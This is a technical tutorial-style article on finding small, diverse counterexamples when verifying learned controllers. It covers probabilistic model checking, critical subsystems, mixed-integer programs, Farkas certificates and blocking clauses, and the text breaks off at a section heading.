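# Generating diverse small counterexamples for verifying learned controllers

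## Controllers, counterexamples and the loop that connects them

A controller, or policy, is a rule that chooses an action from the observed state of a system. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, but increasingly they train them, often as neural networks that improve by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. A trained network can do well on average and still fail in rare situations, and nobody can identify those situations from its weights alone. One way to check a controller is to search for counterexamples, which are concrete evidence that it breaks its safety requirement. Engineers can then use the counterexamples to correct the controller and search again.

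A crash that unfolds over two thousand time steps among a dozen other vehicles is an awkward counterexample to study or to replay in training, and fifty nearly identical crashes may provide little more information than one. Researchers therefore often look for counterexamples that are small and diverse, though different methods define these terms differently. Only experiments can settle whether either property leads to a safer controller.

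### A car that has to stop

In a simple example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its state consists of its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The controller reads the state many times a second and each time chooses an action, which here is how hard to brake. The environment is everything else that determines what happens next, such as the mechanics of the car and the grip of the road. A run (also called a "trace", "trajectory" or "path") is the sequence of states and actions from the start until the car has stopped or crashed. The safety requirement is that the car never hits the obstacle. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) describes an insulin pump in the same terms. The pump is the controller, the patient's body is the environment, and the requirement is that glucose stays between 70 and 200 at all times.

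The requirement is about states, but the mistake is usually an earlier action. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from an obstacle, it has not crashed yet, but every available action ends in a crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a car in this position to explain why suppressing actions that lead directly to an unsafe state is not enough. They call the states from which failure is unavoidable the losing set. The controller must avoid the whole set, and the action that took the car into it may come many steps before the crash.

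Roads vary, so the same action in the same state can have different results. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, also include a reward for each state and action, from which the controller learns, and labels that mark some states as unsafe. Their safety requirement is

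P≤λ [F unsafe]

where F stands for "eventually": the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must be at most λ. Once we fix the policy, no choices remain in the model. It becomes a Markov chain, and the probability of failure is a single number. Ji and Filieri use a stricter reading, in which the bound must hold under every policy that the model allows. A counterexample in their sense therefore also picks out the actions that cause the violation.

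### Why one crash may not be enough

A single crash refutes "the car never hits the obstacle" but not "the car hits the obstacle in at most 20% of runs", because a controller that crashes with probability 20% satisfies the second claim. A few crashes may not refute it either, since that controller will crash three or more times in ten runs about 32% of the time.

When the probabilities in the model are known, one can add up the probabilities of failing runs until the total exceeds λ, without sampling. For this kind of requirement, Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a counterexample as a set of failing runs whose combined probability exceeds the bound. They also show how unhelpful such a set can be. In their example, a system goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. On either side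 it loops in one state for a while and then reaches a bad state. The left-hand loop ends with probability 0.5 at each step and the right-hand loop with probability 0.01. The system always fails in the end, so it breaks a bound of 0.5.

The six most probable runs in this system all go left and differ only in how often they circle. The most probable run on the right has a probability of 0.006, because the right side's total probability of 0.6 is spread over many runs of different lengths. If we list runs from most to least probable, we need 26 of them for their total probability to exceed 0.5. Worse, the top of the list is misleading, because perfectly repairing the left side would still leave a failure probability of 0.6.

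### Four forms of counterexample

The same violation has a much shorter description, consisting of only the initial state, the right-hand loop and the right-hand bad state. These three states give a failure probability of 0.6, which is above the bound, whatever happens in the rest of the model. Such a fragment is called a critical subsystem, which *The COMICS Tool* (2012) defines as a subset of the model's states and transitions within which the probability of reaching the target states still exceeds λ. The natural measure of its size is the number of states or transitions. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, point out that even critical subsystems can be too large to debug by hand. They instead count commands in the model's source description, since those are what an engineer would edit. Finding the smallest critical subsystem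 of a Markov decision process is NP-complete, and the next section covers algorithms for it.

At the other extreme, a counterexample can be a single state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and forward must never score highest, even if the distance sensor is slightly off. A single sensor reading for which forward does score highest is a counterexample, and it involves no run or model of the environment. Because a single state is a point, it can't be shrunk. The closest thing it has to a size is the distance between the reading and the normal one around which the search took place.

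The run lies between these two. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a run by its disturbances, the things the environment does to the system over time, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping out. A counterexample is then a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its requirement. One can measure its length in time steps or count the elements of the scenario, such as pedestrians and other cars. These measures can rank counterexamples differently, since a crash with one pedestrian can take longer to develop than a crash with five.

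The remaining form is the region, a set of states in which the controller fails or its safety proof fails. Its size is its volume. Small is no longer obviously better here, because a larger region contains more failing states, but the region's description should ideally be short. According to Marzari and colleagues, exact methods often break the unsafe states into so many pieces that the computer runs out of memory.

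### The counterexample-guided loop

In a counterexample-guided loop, a learner proposes controllers and a checker looks for counterexamples. Suppose the learner proposes a network that starts to brake 30 metres before the obstacle. The checker returns a run at 25 metres per second, where the car needs 39 metres to stop. The learner adds this case to its training data and produces a network that brakes at 45 metres. The checker then returns a run at 20 metres per second on a wet road, where braking is half as strong and the car needs 50 metres. The loop repeats until the checker finds no counterexample or time runs out.

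The same loop can produce a proof of safety along with the controller. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a version in which the learner trains a neural network on sampled behaviour to serve as a certificate, a function whose existence implies that the system meets its requirement. A solver then checks the certificate's conditions against the full model. A counterexample here is a state where those conditions fail, although the controller may still be safe there.

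The loop must end if there are only finitely many candidate controllers and the learner never proposes one that an earlier counterexample rules out, because each round eliminates at least the current candidate. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) analyses how the type of counterexample affects what such a loop can learn, and a later section covers its theorems on size. The termination argument does not fit neural networks well, because training may fail to remove the fault, or may remove it and bring back an old one. Ravanbakhsh warns that updating a controller can introduce new faulty scenarios, and Kresse and colleagues raise the same problem with retraining, which changes the controller everywhere at once.

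Baheri (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement*, gives a convergence proof for a loop of this kind. The checker uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next scenario to simulate. It minimises a robustness score that is negative when the run is unsafe. The proof assumes that no update to the controller lowers this score, which is hard to ensure in practice. Even under that assumption, the score could level off below zero, leaving the controller unsafe.

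### What "none found" means

Checkers are either verifiers or falsifiers, and the difference matters most when they find no counterexample. A verifier can prove that none exists within its model, while a falsifier searches for failures by simulation and can never prove that there are none.

α,β-CROWN is a widely used verifier for neural networks, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to controllers. The user writes the condition as F(x) > 0 for every state x in a box, where F combines the network with the equations of motion. The program computes a guaranteed lower bound on F over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout. If not, the program splits the box and tries again on the parts, where the bounds are tighter. The result is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

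Verifiers of this type compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains everything the system could do and usually somewhat more. If this set is safe, the system is safe too. If it touches an unsafe state, the result is "unknown", because the cause may be a real failure or just the slack in the approximation. Kresse and colleagues therefore call a controller "certified safe" when the check succeeds, and stress that a controller without a certificate is not necessarily unsafe. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can decide safety exactly. A "verified" result applies to the real system only if the model covers what that system does, so a proof that assumes dry asphalt doesn't establish safety on wet roads.

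When a falsifier finds no counterexample, the result can at best support a statistical claim. Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that if the true failure probability is p₀ or more, the chance of N runs without a failure is at most 2e^(−2Np₀²). By this bound, it takes about 18,400 clean runs to rule out a failure probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The bound is very loose for rare events. The chance of N clean runs is in fact at most (1 − p₀)^N, so 299 runs are enough. Both calculations require independent runs under conditions that match those the controller will meet in use. A guided search deliberately departs from those conditions to find failures sooner, so neither calculation applies to its clean runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the general point that conclusions from simulation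 depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones.

A search that finds no counterexample can be weak evidence that a controller is correct. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compares four falsifiers on a set of controllers, several of them learned. Each falsifier failed to break some controller that another one broke. One falsifier found a failure in 25 of 30 attempts against a learned cruise controller, but in only 1 of 30 against another trained for the same task with a different algorithm. Someone who made only a few attempts on the second controller would probably have concluded that it was correct.

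### Where checking stands in 2026

A verifier is always preferable, but many learned controllers don't have one yet. Marzari and colleagues find that the most mature tools check one decision at a time, without a model of what follows. The policies in their comparison are fully connected networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and a simulated lunar lander, which are modest by current standards. Mapping a whole unsafe region takes far more computation than finding one bad state in it. On a collision-avoidance task, the exact method needed 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods recovered about 90% of the region in between 0.3 and 12.8 seconds. There is no standard benchmark for checks over whole runs. Verifying networks with memory, transformers and teams of controllers remains an open problem.

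*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from robotics. Methods that translate the environment into a finite model can handle the richest requirements, but a faithful finite model is rarely available. Methods that track the set of reachable states scale better, but they need accurate and mostly deterministic models, and they have mostly succeeded only on small simulations of quadrotors or simplified cars. Falsification gives up the guarantee, but it needs far fewer assumptions about the network and the environment and copes better with realistic systems. It is often the only practical option for a large controller in a complicated simulator.

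### The simulation budget

Simulation is not free, and a detailed driving simulator can be slow. The simulation budget is the number of simulated runs, or steps, that one can afford to spend on counterexamples from beginning to end. Four activities draw on it:

- finding a failure
- shortening it, since each attempt to leave something out takes a new run to see whether the failure persists
- replaying it in training
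- checking the new controller

Suppose, to use made-up but plausible numbers, that the budget is 10,000 runs and the car crashes once in a thousand. Random search then needs 1,000 runs on average to find one crash. If the scenario has 20 elements, trying to remove each of them once takes 20 more. Showing with 95% confidence that the corrected car crashes less than once in a thousand runs takes 2,995 runs without a crash. One crash and one final check therefore use about 4,000 of the 10,000 runs, before any training. A better search would reduce the 1,000 runs but not the 2,995.

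The budget limits some methods more than others. A verifier uses computing time and may need no simulated runs. Ji and Filieri build a compact model from the controller's past experience and train the controller inside critical subsystems of that model, so that fewer failures happen in the real environment. Resource use is therefore hard to compare across settings, and a method that needs few runs may need a lot of solver time.

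### Small and varied

Ji and Filieri want several diverse counterexamples, to give a fuller picture of the ways the controller can fail, and they want each one to be small so that training on it is fast. However, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure mode, a group of failures with a common cause or pattern. For example, a search that has found one way to crash the car will often find it again with the pedestrian half a metre further to the left.

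The goals of making counterexamples small and keeping them diverse can also conflict. Shrinking counterexamples may remove the differences between them. For example, a crash on a wet road behind a lorry and a crash on a wet road near a cyclist may both reduce to a wet road. This is useful if the road was the whole cause, but it hides a second fault if the controller also misjudges cyclists. The two goals also compete for a limited number of runs, since runs used to shrink one failure can't be used to search for another.

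Size and variety can conflict even with unlimited computation. In the system of Andrés and colleagues, with its bound of 0.5, the smallest critical subsystem has three states and contains only the right-hand side. The left side has a probability of 0.4, so it cannot exceed the bound alone. A counterexample that shows the left-hand failure must therefore include the right-hand one too, which takes all five states. If the bound were 0.3, each side would be a three-state counterexample by itself, and the two would share only the initial state.

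## Computing the smallest counterexample in a probabilistic model

In a system with five states, one can find the smallest critical subsystem by inspection. Models of real protocols can have tens of thousands of states, so a program has to search them. A probabilistic model checker, which tests whether a model meets its bound, doesn't also produce a counterexample. It solves equations for the probability of failure, and the resulting number doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) therefore surveys separate algorithms for finding counterexamples. These algorithms assume a finite model with known probabilities, so they need computing time but no simulated runs.

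### Adding up the most probable runs

Once we fix the policy, the model is a Markov chain, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Han and Katoen (2007), in *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, find the most probable failing run by giving each transition with probability p a length of −log p. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable run to an unsafe state is the shortest path to it. Standard algorithms find that path in polynomial time.

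The search, known as a k-shortest-path search, then continues to the second shortest path, the third and so on until the total probability exceeds λ. No smaller set of runs can exceed λ, because the k most probable runs have the highest total probability of any k runs. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) also covers requirements with a time limit, such as "no failure within 20 steps", by capping the number of transitions in a path.

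Loops make the list of runs long, as in the example of Andrés and colleagues. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, use a smaller system that moves from q₁ to q₂, and from there either exits to the unsafe state q₃ with probability ε or returns to q₁. A run that exits in round k has probability (1 − ε)^(k−1) · ε, so the first n runs have a total probability of

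1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1, six runs have a total probability of 0.469 and seven have 0.522, so it takes seven runs to exceed a bound of 0.5 and 44 to exceed 0.99. Written out in full, those 44 runs list 2,024 states, although the model has only three. The system also violates the requirement that the probability of failure be strictly less than 1, but no finite set of runs can prove this.

The search takes time polynomial in the number of runs, but that number can be huge even when the model has a short description. If ε is one in a million, exceeding 0.5 takes 693,147 runs. Case studies in Damman's thesis, *Representing PCTL counterexamples* (2008), confirm that the number of runs may grow exponentially in practice. Its remedies include merging states that behave alike and writing the runs as a regular expression, a notation in which "go round the loop any number of times, then exit" is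 a single item.

### Keeping part of the model instead

A critical subsystem avoids this growth because it contains the loop once, however many times a run goes round it. For the system above, it consists of q₁, q₂ and q₃, whether the bound is 0.5 or 0.99. To form a subsystem, one deletes some states or transitions and redirects their probability to a safe end state. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) proves that this never raises the probability of failure, so if the subsystem's failure probability exceeds λ, the whole model's does too.

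The subsystem's use determines which of its elements should be few. Wimmer and colleagues cover the different cases with a single concept, the label. They call each possible outcome of an action a branch and attach one or more labels to it. A counterexample keeps some of the labels, and it keeps a branch only if it keeps all of that branch's labels. A set of labels is critical if, under the worst policy, the remaining branches still lead to an unsafe state with probability greater than λ. Each label has a weight, and the smallest critical label set is the one with the lowest total weight.

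With one label per state, this gives the critical subsystem with the fewest states. With one label per command, it gives the counterexample that uses the fewest lines of the model's source description. Labels can also stand for whole modules or for the values a variable can take. If several components run the same code, their matching commands can share a label, so that the counterexample treats all the components alike.

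The following model is small enough to solve by hand. It starts in s₀, the bound is λ = 0.2, and any probability missing from the table goes to a safe end state.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a | s₁ | 0.5 |
| s₀ | b | s₂ | 0.8 |
| s₁ | a | unsafe | 0.6 |
| s₁ | c | unsafe | 0.5 |
| s₂ | a | s₃ | 0.5 |
| s₃ | a | unsafe | 0.7 |

Let each pair of a state and an action have its own label with weight 1, and write s₀a for "action a in state s₀". Three sets of pairs exceed the bound and contain nothing superfluous:

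- A = {s₀a, s₁a}, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- B = {s₀a, s₁c}, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- C = {s₀b, s₂a, s₃a}, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

A and B are equally small, and C is larger by one pair. If we had labelled states instead, A and B would be the same subsystem, because both pass through s₀ and s₁. The choice of labels therefore affects which counterexamples count as different and which count as small.

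### The mixed-integer program

Wimmer and colleagues find the smallest critical label set with a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and some of its variables may only take whole values. The main variables are:

- x(ℓ), which is 1 if the counterexample keeps label ℓ and 0 if not
- σ(s, α), which is 1 if the policy chooses action α in state s and 0 if not
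- p(s), a lower estimate of the probability of failure from state s, using only what the counterexample keeps
- p(s, α, s′), the part of this probability that comes from the branch leading from s to s′ under α

The expression to minimise is

Σ w(ℓ) · x(ℓ) − ½ · w_min · p(s₀)

where w(ℓ) is the weight of label ℓ and w_min is the smallest positive weight. The first term is the size of the counterexample. The second breaks ties in favour of the more probable one. When all weights are 1, it is never worth more than half a label, so the solver cannot gain by adding a label just to raise the probability.

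The constraints describe what makes a label set critical. Lines 3 to 7 apply to states that are not yet unsafe. Lines 8 and 9 use two more variables, a rank r(s) between 0 and 1 and a marker t(s, α, s′) that is 0 or 1.

| Line | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p(s₀) > λ | The part that the counterexample keeps must exceed the bound. |
| 2 | p(s) = 1 if s is unsafe | A run that reaches an unsafe state has failed. |
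| 3 | Σ σ(s, α) over all α ≤ 1 | The policy chooses at most one action in each state. |
| 4 | p(s) ≤ Σ σ(s, α) over all α | A state without a chosen action contributes nothing. |
| 5 | p(s, α, s′) ≤ x(ℓ) for each label ℓ of the branch | A branch contributes nothing if one of its labels is missing. |
| 6 | p(s, α, s′) ≤ P(s, α, s′) · p(s′) | A branch contributes at most its own probability times the probability of failing afterwards. |
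| 7 | p(s) ≤ 1 − σ(s, α) + Σ p(s, α, s′) over all s′ | The estimate for a state is at most the sum over the branches of its chosen action. |
| 8 | σ(s, α) = Σ t(s, α, s′) over all s′ | If the policy chooses an action that could keep it in an endless loop, the solver must mark exactly one of its branches. |
| 9 | r(s) < r(s′) + 1 − t(s, α, s′) | The rank must rise along a marked branch. |

The term 1 − σ(s, α) in line 7 switches off the constraint for actions that the policy does not choose. For those actions, the term equals 1, so the upper limit on p(s) is at least 1 and has no effect because p(s) is a probability. Line 9 uses the same technique.

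Suppose the solver keeps s₀a and s₁a and lets the policy choose action a in both states. Line 2 sets the estimate for the unsafe state to 1. Lines 6 and 7 then allow p(s₁) to rise to 0.6 and p(s₀) to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which satisfies line 1. If the solver drops s₁a to save a label, line 5 reduces that branch to 0. Line 7 then reduces p(s₁) to 0, followed by p(s₀), so line 1 fails. No single pair is enough, and the only two pairs that work together are those in A and those in B. The objective is 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 for A, 2 − 0.125 = 1.875 for B and 3 − 0.14 = 2.86 for C, so the program returns A. Returning B and C as well requires additional constraints, which the next section covers.

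This model has no loops, so it doesn't need lines 8 and 9. To show why other models do, Wimmer and colleagues use two states that each have an action leading to the other with certainty. If the policy chooses both actions, the run goes back and forth forever and never fails. But lines 6 and 7 only require p(s₀) ≤ p(s₁) and p(s₁) ≤ p(s₀), so the solver could set both values to 1 and return a counterexample that never reaches an unsafe state. Lines 8 and 9 prevent this because the loop would need both r(s₀) < r(s₁) and r(s₁) < r(s₀), which is impossible. The two actions can't just be deleted beforehand, because a policy can safely use either one if it leaves the loop from the other state.

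A loop that loses some probability on each round can't cause this error. If p(s₀) ≤ 0.5 · p(s₁) and p(s₁) ≤ p(s₀), both values must be 0. The program therefore needs the extra lines only for states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, which Wimmer and colleagues call problematic states. They prove that every critical label set corresponds to a solution of the constraints and that every solution gives a critical label set. The estimates p(s) can be too low but never too high, so the solver cannot report a false violation.

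### Sizes and solving times

A solver for such programs first ignores the restriction to whole numbers. The resulting problem is easy to solve, and its solution gives a lower bound on the size of the answer. The solver then tries out values for the restricted variables, discarding any option whose lower bound exceeds the size of the best solution so far. It has proved that this solution is the smallest once the solution's size equals the lowest bound among the remaining options.

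Wimmer and colleagues tested the program on models of network and consensus protocols, with a limit of ten minutes. The times in the table below are for finding the smallest set of commands. The critical subsystems with the fewest states come from separate runs with the same time limit. "At most" marks sizes that the solver could not prove to be the smallest.

| Model | States in the model | States in the smallest subsystem | Commands in the smallest set | Time |
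|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin, small | 144 | 13 | 9 of 14 | 69 s |
| Shared coin, large | 784 | at most 83 | at most 9 of 14 | over 600 s |
| FireWire, short delay | 1,743 | 412 | 28 of 68 | 29 s |
| Wireless LAN, two collisions | 6,063 | 121 | at most 33 of 70 | over 600 s |
| Ethernet, longer backoff | 7,958 | at most 1,769 | 36 of 38 | 77 s |
| Wireless LAN, one collision | 96,419 | 7 | 8 of 78 | 2 s |

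The number of states is a poor guide to solving time. The largest model took two seconds and the smallest took over a minute. In the largest model, only 14 of the 78 commands are relevant to the requirement, and its program has 192 constraints.

The size of a counterexample also depends on whether we count states or commands. For the Ethernet model, a subsystem with 22% of the states is enough to exceed the bound, but doing so takes 36 of the 38 commands. An engineer would learn almost nothing from that set of commands about which lines to edit.

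When the solver ran out of time, it had usually found a good solution but could not prove that nothing smaller existed. Wimmer and colleagues added redundant constraints, for example that a chosen action must lead to an unsafe state or to a state where the policy chooses another action. These constraints do not change the answer, but they raise the lower bound on its size, so the solver can discard options sooner. For the wireless model with two collisions, the bound rose from 15 commands to 31. The best solution had 33, so it was at most two commands larger than the smallest counterexample.

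Small sets of commands can point to a fault. In the coin protocol, processes flip a coin to decide whether to raise or lower a shared counter. Wimmer and colleagues planted a fault by making the coin land on one side 80% of the time. The smallest critical set did not include the command that raises the counter, so the protocol can break its bound without the counter ever going up. This suggests that something is wrong with the coin. However, this is one example with a known fault, and their experiments measured size and computing resources, not whether engineers find faults faster.

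The model checker Storm can also find the smallest failing part of a model's source code. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a guided search through candidate parts of the code. The search chooses commands and calculates probabilities in separate steps, while the mixed-integer program has to handle both together. Wimmer and colleagues found a method of this type significantly faster on many of their benchmarks.

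A set of states or commands does not show which of the policy's decisions matter most. In *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues describe the failing policy itself as a decision tree. They weight each state by how likely the policy is to visit it on the way to failure, so the tree can be imprecise about states that hardly matter. They also accept a policy that fails slightly less often than the worst one if it is much simpler to describe. Some of their models were too large to fit in the computer's memory, yet the trees had only several dozen nodes. Size here means the number of nodes in the tree, so a policy with a small tree may still pass through thousands of states.

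### Why there is no fast exact method

Finding the smallest critical subsystem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every model, although it is easy to check whether a given subsystem is critical and has at most k states. Chadha and Viswanathan prove the NP-completeness by reduction from the problem of deciding whether q sets from a collection of three-item sets can cover all 3q items, as do Wimmer and colleagues.

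In the model of the puzzle, the initial state leads to each item with probability 1/(3q). For each item, the policy chooses a set that contains it, and every set leads to the unsafe state. If the bound is just below 1, a counterexample must keep every item and at least one set for each. The smallest counterexample keeps as few sets as possible, so counting its sets solves the puzzle.

Funke and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete for Markov chains, even those without loops. Markov chains have no choice of actions, so that choice can't be the only source of difficulty. The problem becomes easy if the chain is a tree, whose branches never rejoin. An algorithm can then work up from the leaves and record, for each state, the highest probability of failure achievable from there with one state, two states and so on. Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier (2021), in *Witnessing subsystems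 for probabilistic systems with low tree width*, prove that the problem is still NP-hard for chains that only resemble trees or paths.

Finding a nearly smallest counterexample may also be hard. Chadha and Viswanathan prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterexample reasonably close to the smallest size. However, their proof uses a requirement that combines many conditions, so it does not establish whether the same is true for a single bound on the probability of failure.

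A counterexample from which nothing more can be removed is much easier to find than the smallest one. Chadha and Viswanathan delete each transition in turn and put it back only if the rest no longer violates the requirement. This takes one call to the model checker per transition. The result is minimal, meaning that every remaining transition is necessary, but a smaller counterexample may exist elsewhere in the model.

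The order of deletion decides which counterexample we get. In the worked model, if we first try to delete s₀a, the route through s₂ still has a probability of 0.28, so we keep the deletion and end up with C, which has three pairs instead of two. If we delete s₀b and then s₁a, we get B. We get A only if we delete s₀b and then s₁c.

### Farkas certificates

Funke and colleagues start instead from the question of how to prove that a model breaks its bound. A subsystem is an inconvenient proof because checking it means computing a probability of failure again. They use Farkas' lemma, a classical result about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution, to derive a proof in the form of a list of numbers that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

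We can think of the list as describing a flow of probability. It assigns a number y(s, α) ≥ 0 to every state and action, which is at most the expected number of times that the policy takes this action in this state. The list is a valid certificate if it meets two conditions:

- The flow out of each state is at most the flow into it, where s₀ receives one additional unit at the start.
- The flow into the unsafe states is at least λ.

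For A in the worked model, y(s₀, a) = 1 and y(s₁, a) = 0.5, so the flow into the unsafe state is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. For C, the y values are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, so the flow is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. All other entries are zero.

The non-zero entries mark exactly the pairs in the counterexample. Funke and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The non-zero entries of any certificate form a critical subsystem, and every critical subsystem contains the non-zero entries of some certificate. The smallest counterexample therefore comes from the certificate with the most zeros. The certificates form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners has the maximum number of zeros. Trying every corner works in principle, but it was too slow in their first experiments. Another method is to add a variable for each entry, equal to 1 if the entry is non-zero, and minimise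 the sum of these variables. This is also a mixed-integer program, and its results were comparable to those of the earlier one.

The main practical benefit is a fast heuristic that drops the variables that must be whole numbers and minimises the total flow, Σ y(s, α). This is an ordinary linear program, so it is easy to solve. In the worked model, A needs a total flow of 1.5 to produce a failure probability of 0.30, or 5 units of flow per unit of failure probability. B needs 6 units and C needs about 7.9, so the first linear program puts all the flow on A.

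Total flow is an imperfect measure of a subsystem's size, because a state that the policy rarely visits adds very little flow but still counts as a whole state. To correct for this, the heuristic solves the program again, weighting each entry in the objective by 1/y, where y is its value in the previous solution. Entries that were zero get a very large weight. A state with a flow of 0.01 then has a hundred times the weight of one with a flow of 1, so the solver leaves it out where possible. Funke and colleagues found that the first repetition often made a difference and later ones made hardly any.

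Experiments compared the heuristic with COMICS, which builds a subsystem by adding probable paths until the total probability exceeds the bound λ. COMICS recomputes the probability after each addition, so it slows down as λ rises, whereas the heuristic's running time did not depend on λ. On a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states, one mode of COMICS ran out of memory and the other stopped with an error, while the heuristic used less than 200 megabytes. On Markov decision processes with up to 36,850 states, the heuristic always finished within five minutes, while the exact programs mostly reached their 30-minute limit. In all but one of these comparisons, the heuristic's subsystems were at least as small as the smallest that the exact programs had found by then.

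*SWITSS* (Jantsch, Harder and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool of the same name that implements both the exact program and the heuristic from this work. The tool can minimise labels as well as states, and it returns a certificate with each subsystem. The certificate check allows a small tolerance because solvers round their numbers, so it is not quite a strict proof. The tool also adds new initial weights for the heuristic, based for example on how often the system is expected to visit each state. These produced smaller subsystems for Markov chains but had mixed effects when the model included choices. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates and label-minimal subsystems to requirements that combine several objectives.

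In the slowest configuration, five rounds of the heuristic took 3.5 seconds on a consensus protocol with 786 states, 192 seconds on an anonymity protocol with 27,849 states, and 513 seconds on a network protocol with 66,720 states. The exact program didn't finish within 20 minutes on any of them, so nobody knows how close the heuristic's subsystems are to the smallest possible size. On smaller models, where the exact program finished, the heuristic performed well.

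However, it does not always find the smallest subsystem. In both sets of experiments, raising the bound λ sometimes produced a smaller subsystem. Any subsystem that exceeds a high bound also exceeds a lower one, so the larger subsystem found for the lower bound was not the smallest possible.

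## Getting further, different counterexamples from the same model

If we run a solver twice on the same problem, it will usually return the same counterexample. To get another one, we have to add a constraint that excludes the first. The weakest constraint, "anything except this one", tends to produce a near-copy. In a finite model, the solver moves on to the next best counterexample under the same objective, which often differs from the best in only one element. In a continuous state space, a state that clearly breaks a condition has neighbours that break it too, so if we exclude only that state, the solver can return one of its neighbours. Stronger constraints exclude more at once, but they may also exclude failures that an engineer would want to see.

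### Blocking parts of an earlier counterexample

The worked model from the previous section has three counterexamples with no superfluous pairs: A = {s₀a, s₁a}, B = {s₀a, s₁c} and C = {s₀b, s₂a, s₃a}. A and B differ only in the action chosen in s₁, while C shares no pair with either. The mixed-integer program returns A first. Its variable x(ℓ) is 1 if the counterexample includes the pair ℓ, so we can exclude A, or part of it, by adding one linear constraint.

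| Constraint added after A | What it excludes | Next counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the six x values must differ from those of A | Only the exact set A | B |
| x(s₀a) + x(s₁a) ≤ 1 | A and every larger set that contains it | B |
| x(s₁a) = 0 | Every set that uses A's last action | B |
| x(s₀a) = 0 | Every set that uses A's first action, including B | C |

All four are blocking clauses, constraints that stop the solver from returning all or part of an earlier counterexample again. The first two behave very differently after B, although they look almost equivalent. If we exclude only exact sets, the solver can return A with an irrelevant pair added, such as {s₀a, s₁a, s₂a}. That set has three pairs, like C, but its failure probability is 0.30 and C's is 0.28, so the solver returns it first. There are four such padded copies of A, so C comes seventh. Of the 64 possible sets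 of pairs, 29 exceed the bound, and with exact-set exclusion the solver eventually returns all of them.

The constraint x(s₀a) + x(s₁a) ≤ 1 avoids the padding. If we add the matching constraint after each answer, the solver returns A, B and C, then reports on the fourth run that no solution is left. This proves that the list is complete.

Forbidding the first action gives more varied counterexamples with less work. The solver returns A and then C, and once we forbid s₀b as well, no counterexamples remain. A and C have no pair in common, but we never see B. Whether that matters depends on the repair. If the engineer stops the controller from taking action a in s₀, A and B both disappear, so seeing B would not have helped. If the engineer instead removes action a in s₁, the policy can still switch to action c there and fail with probability 0.25, which is above the bound of 0.2. The next check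 would find this, but it would take another round of the loop.

Listing every minimal counterexample is rarely feasible in a larger model. Suppose the system can fail only by passing through 20 states in a row, and in each of them two actions lead to the next state with certainty. Each combination of actions is then a separate minimal counterexample, so there are 2²⁰ of them, over a million, and they all pass through the same states.

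A compromise is to limit the overlap with each earlier counterexample. For A, the constraint is

Σ x(ℓ) over all ℓ in A ≤ |A| − r

where |A| is the number of pairs in A, and r is how many of them the next counterexample must leave out. With r = 1, this is the constraint in the second row of the table. With r = |A|, the next counterexample can't share anything with A. In the chain of 20 states, r = 20 reduces the list from over a million counterexamples to two. However, if r is greater than 1 and the solver finds no solution, we only know that nothing sufficiently different remains. Ji and Filieri choose what to block at random while they train a controller, as the next section explains.

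### Blocking a whole class of failures

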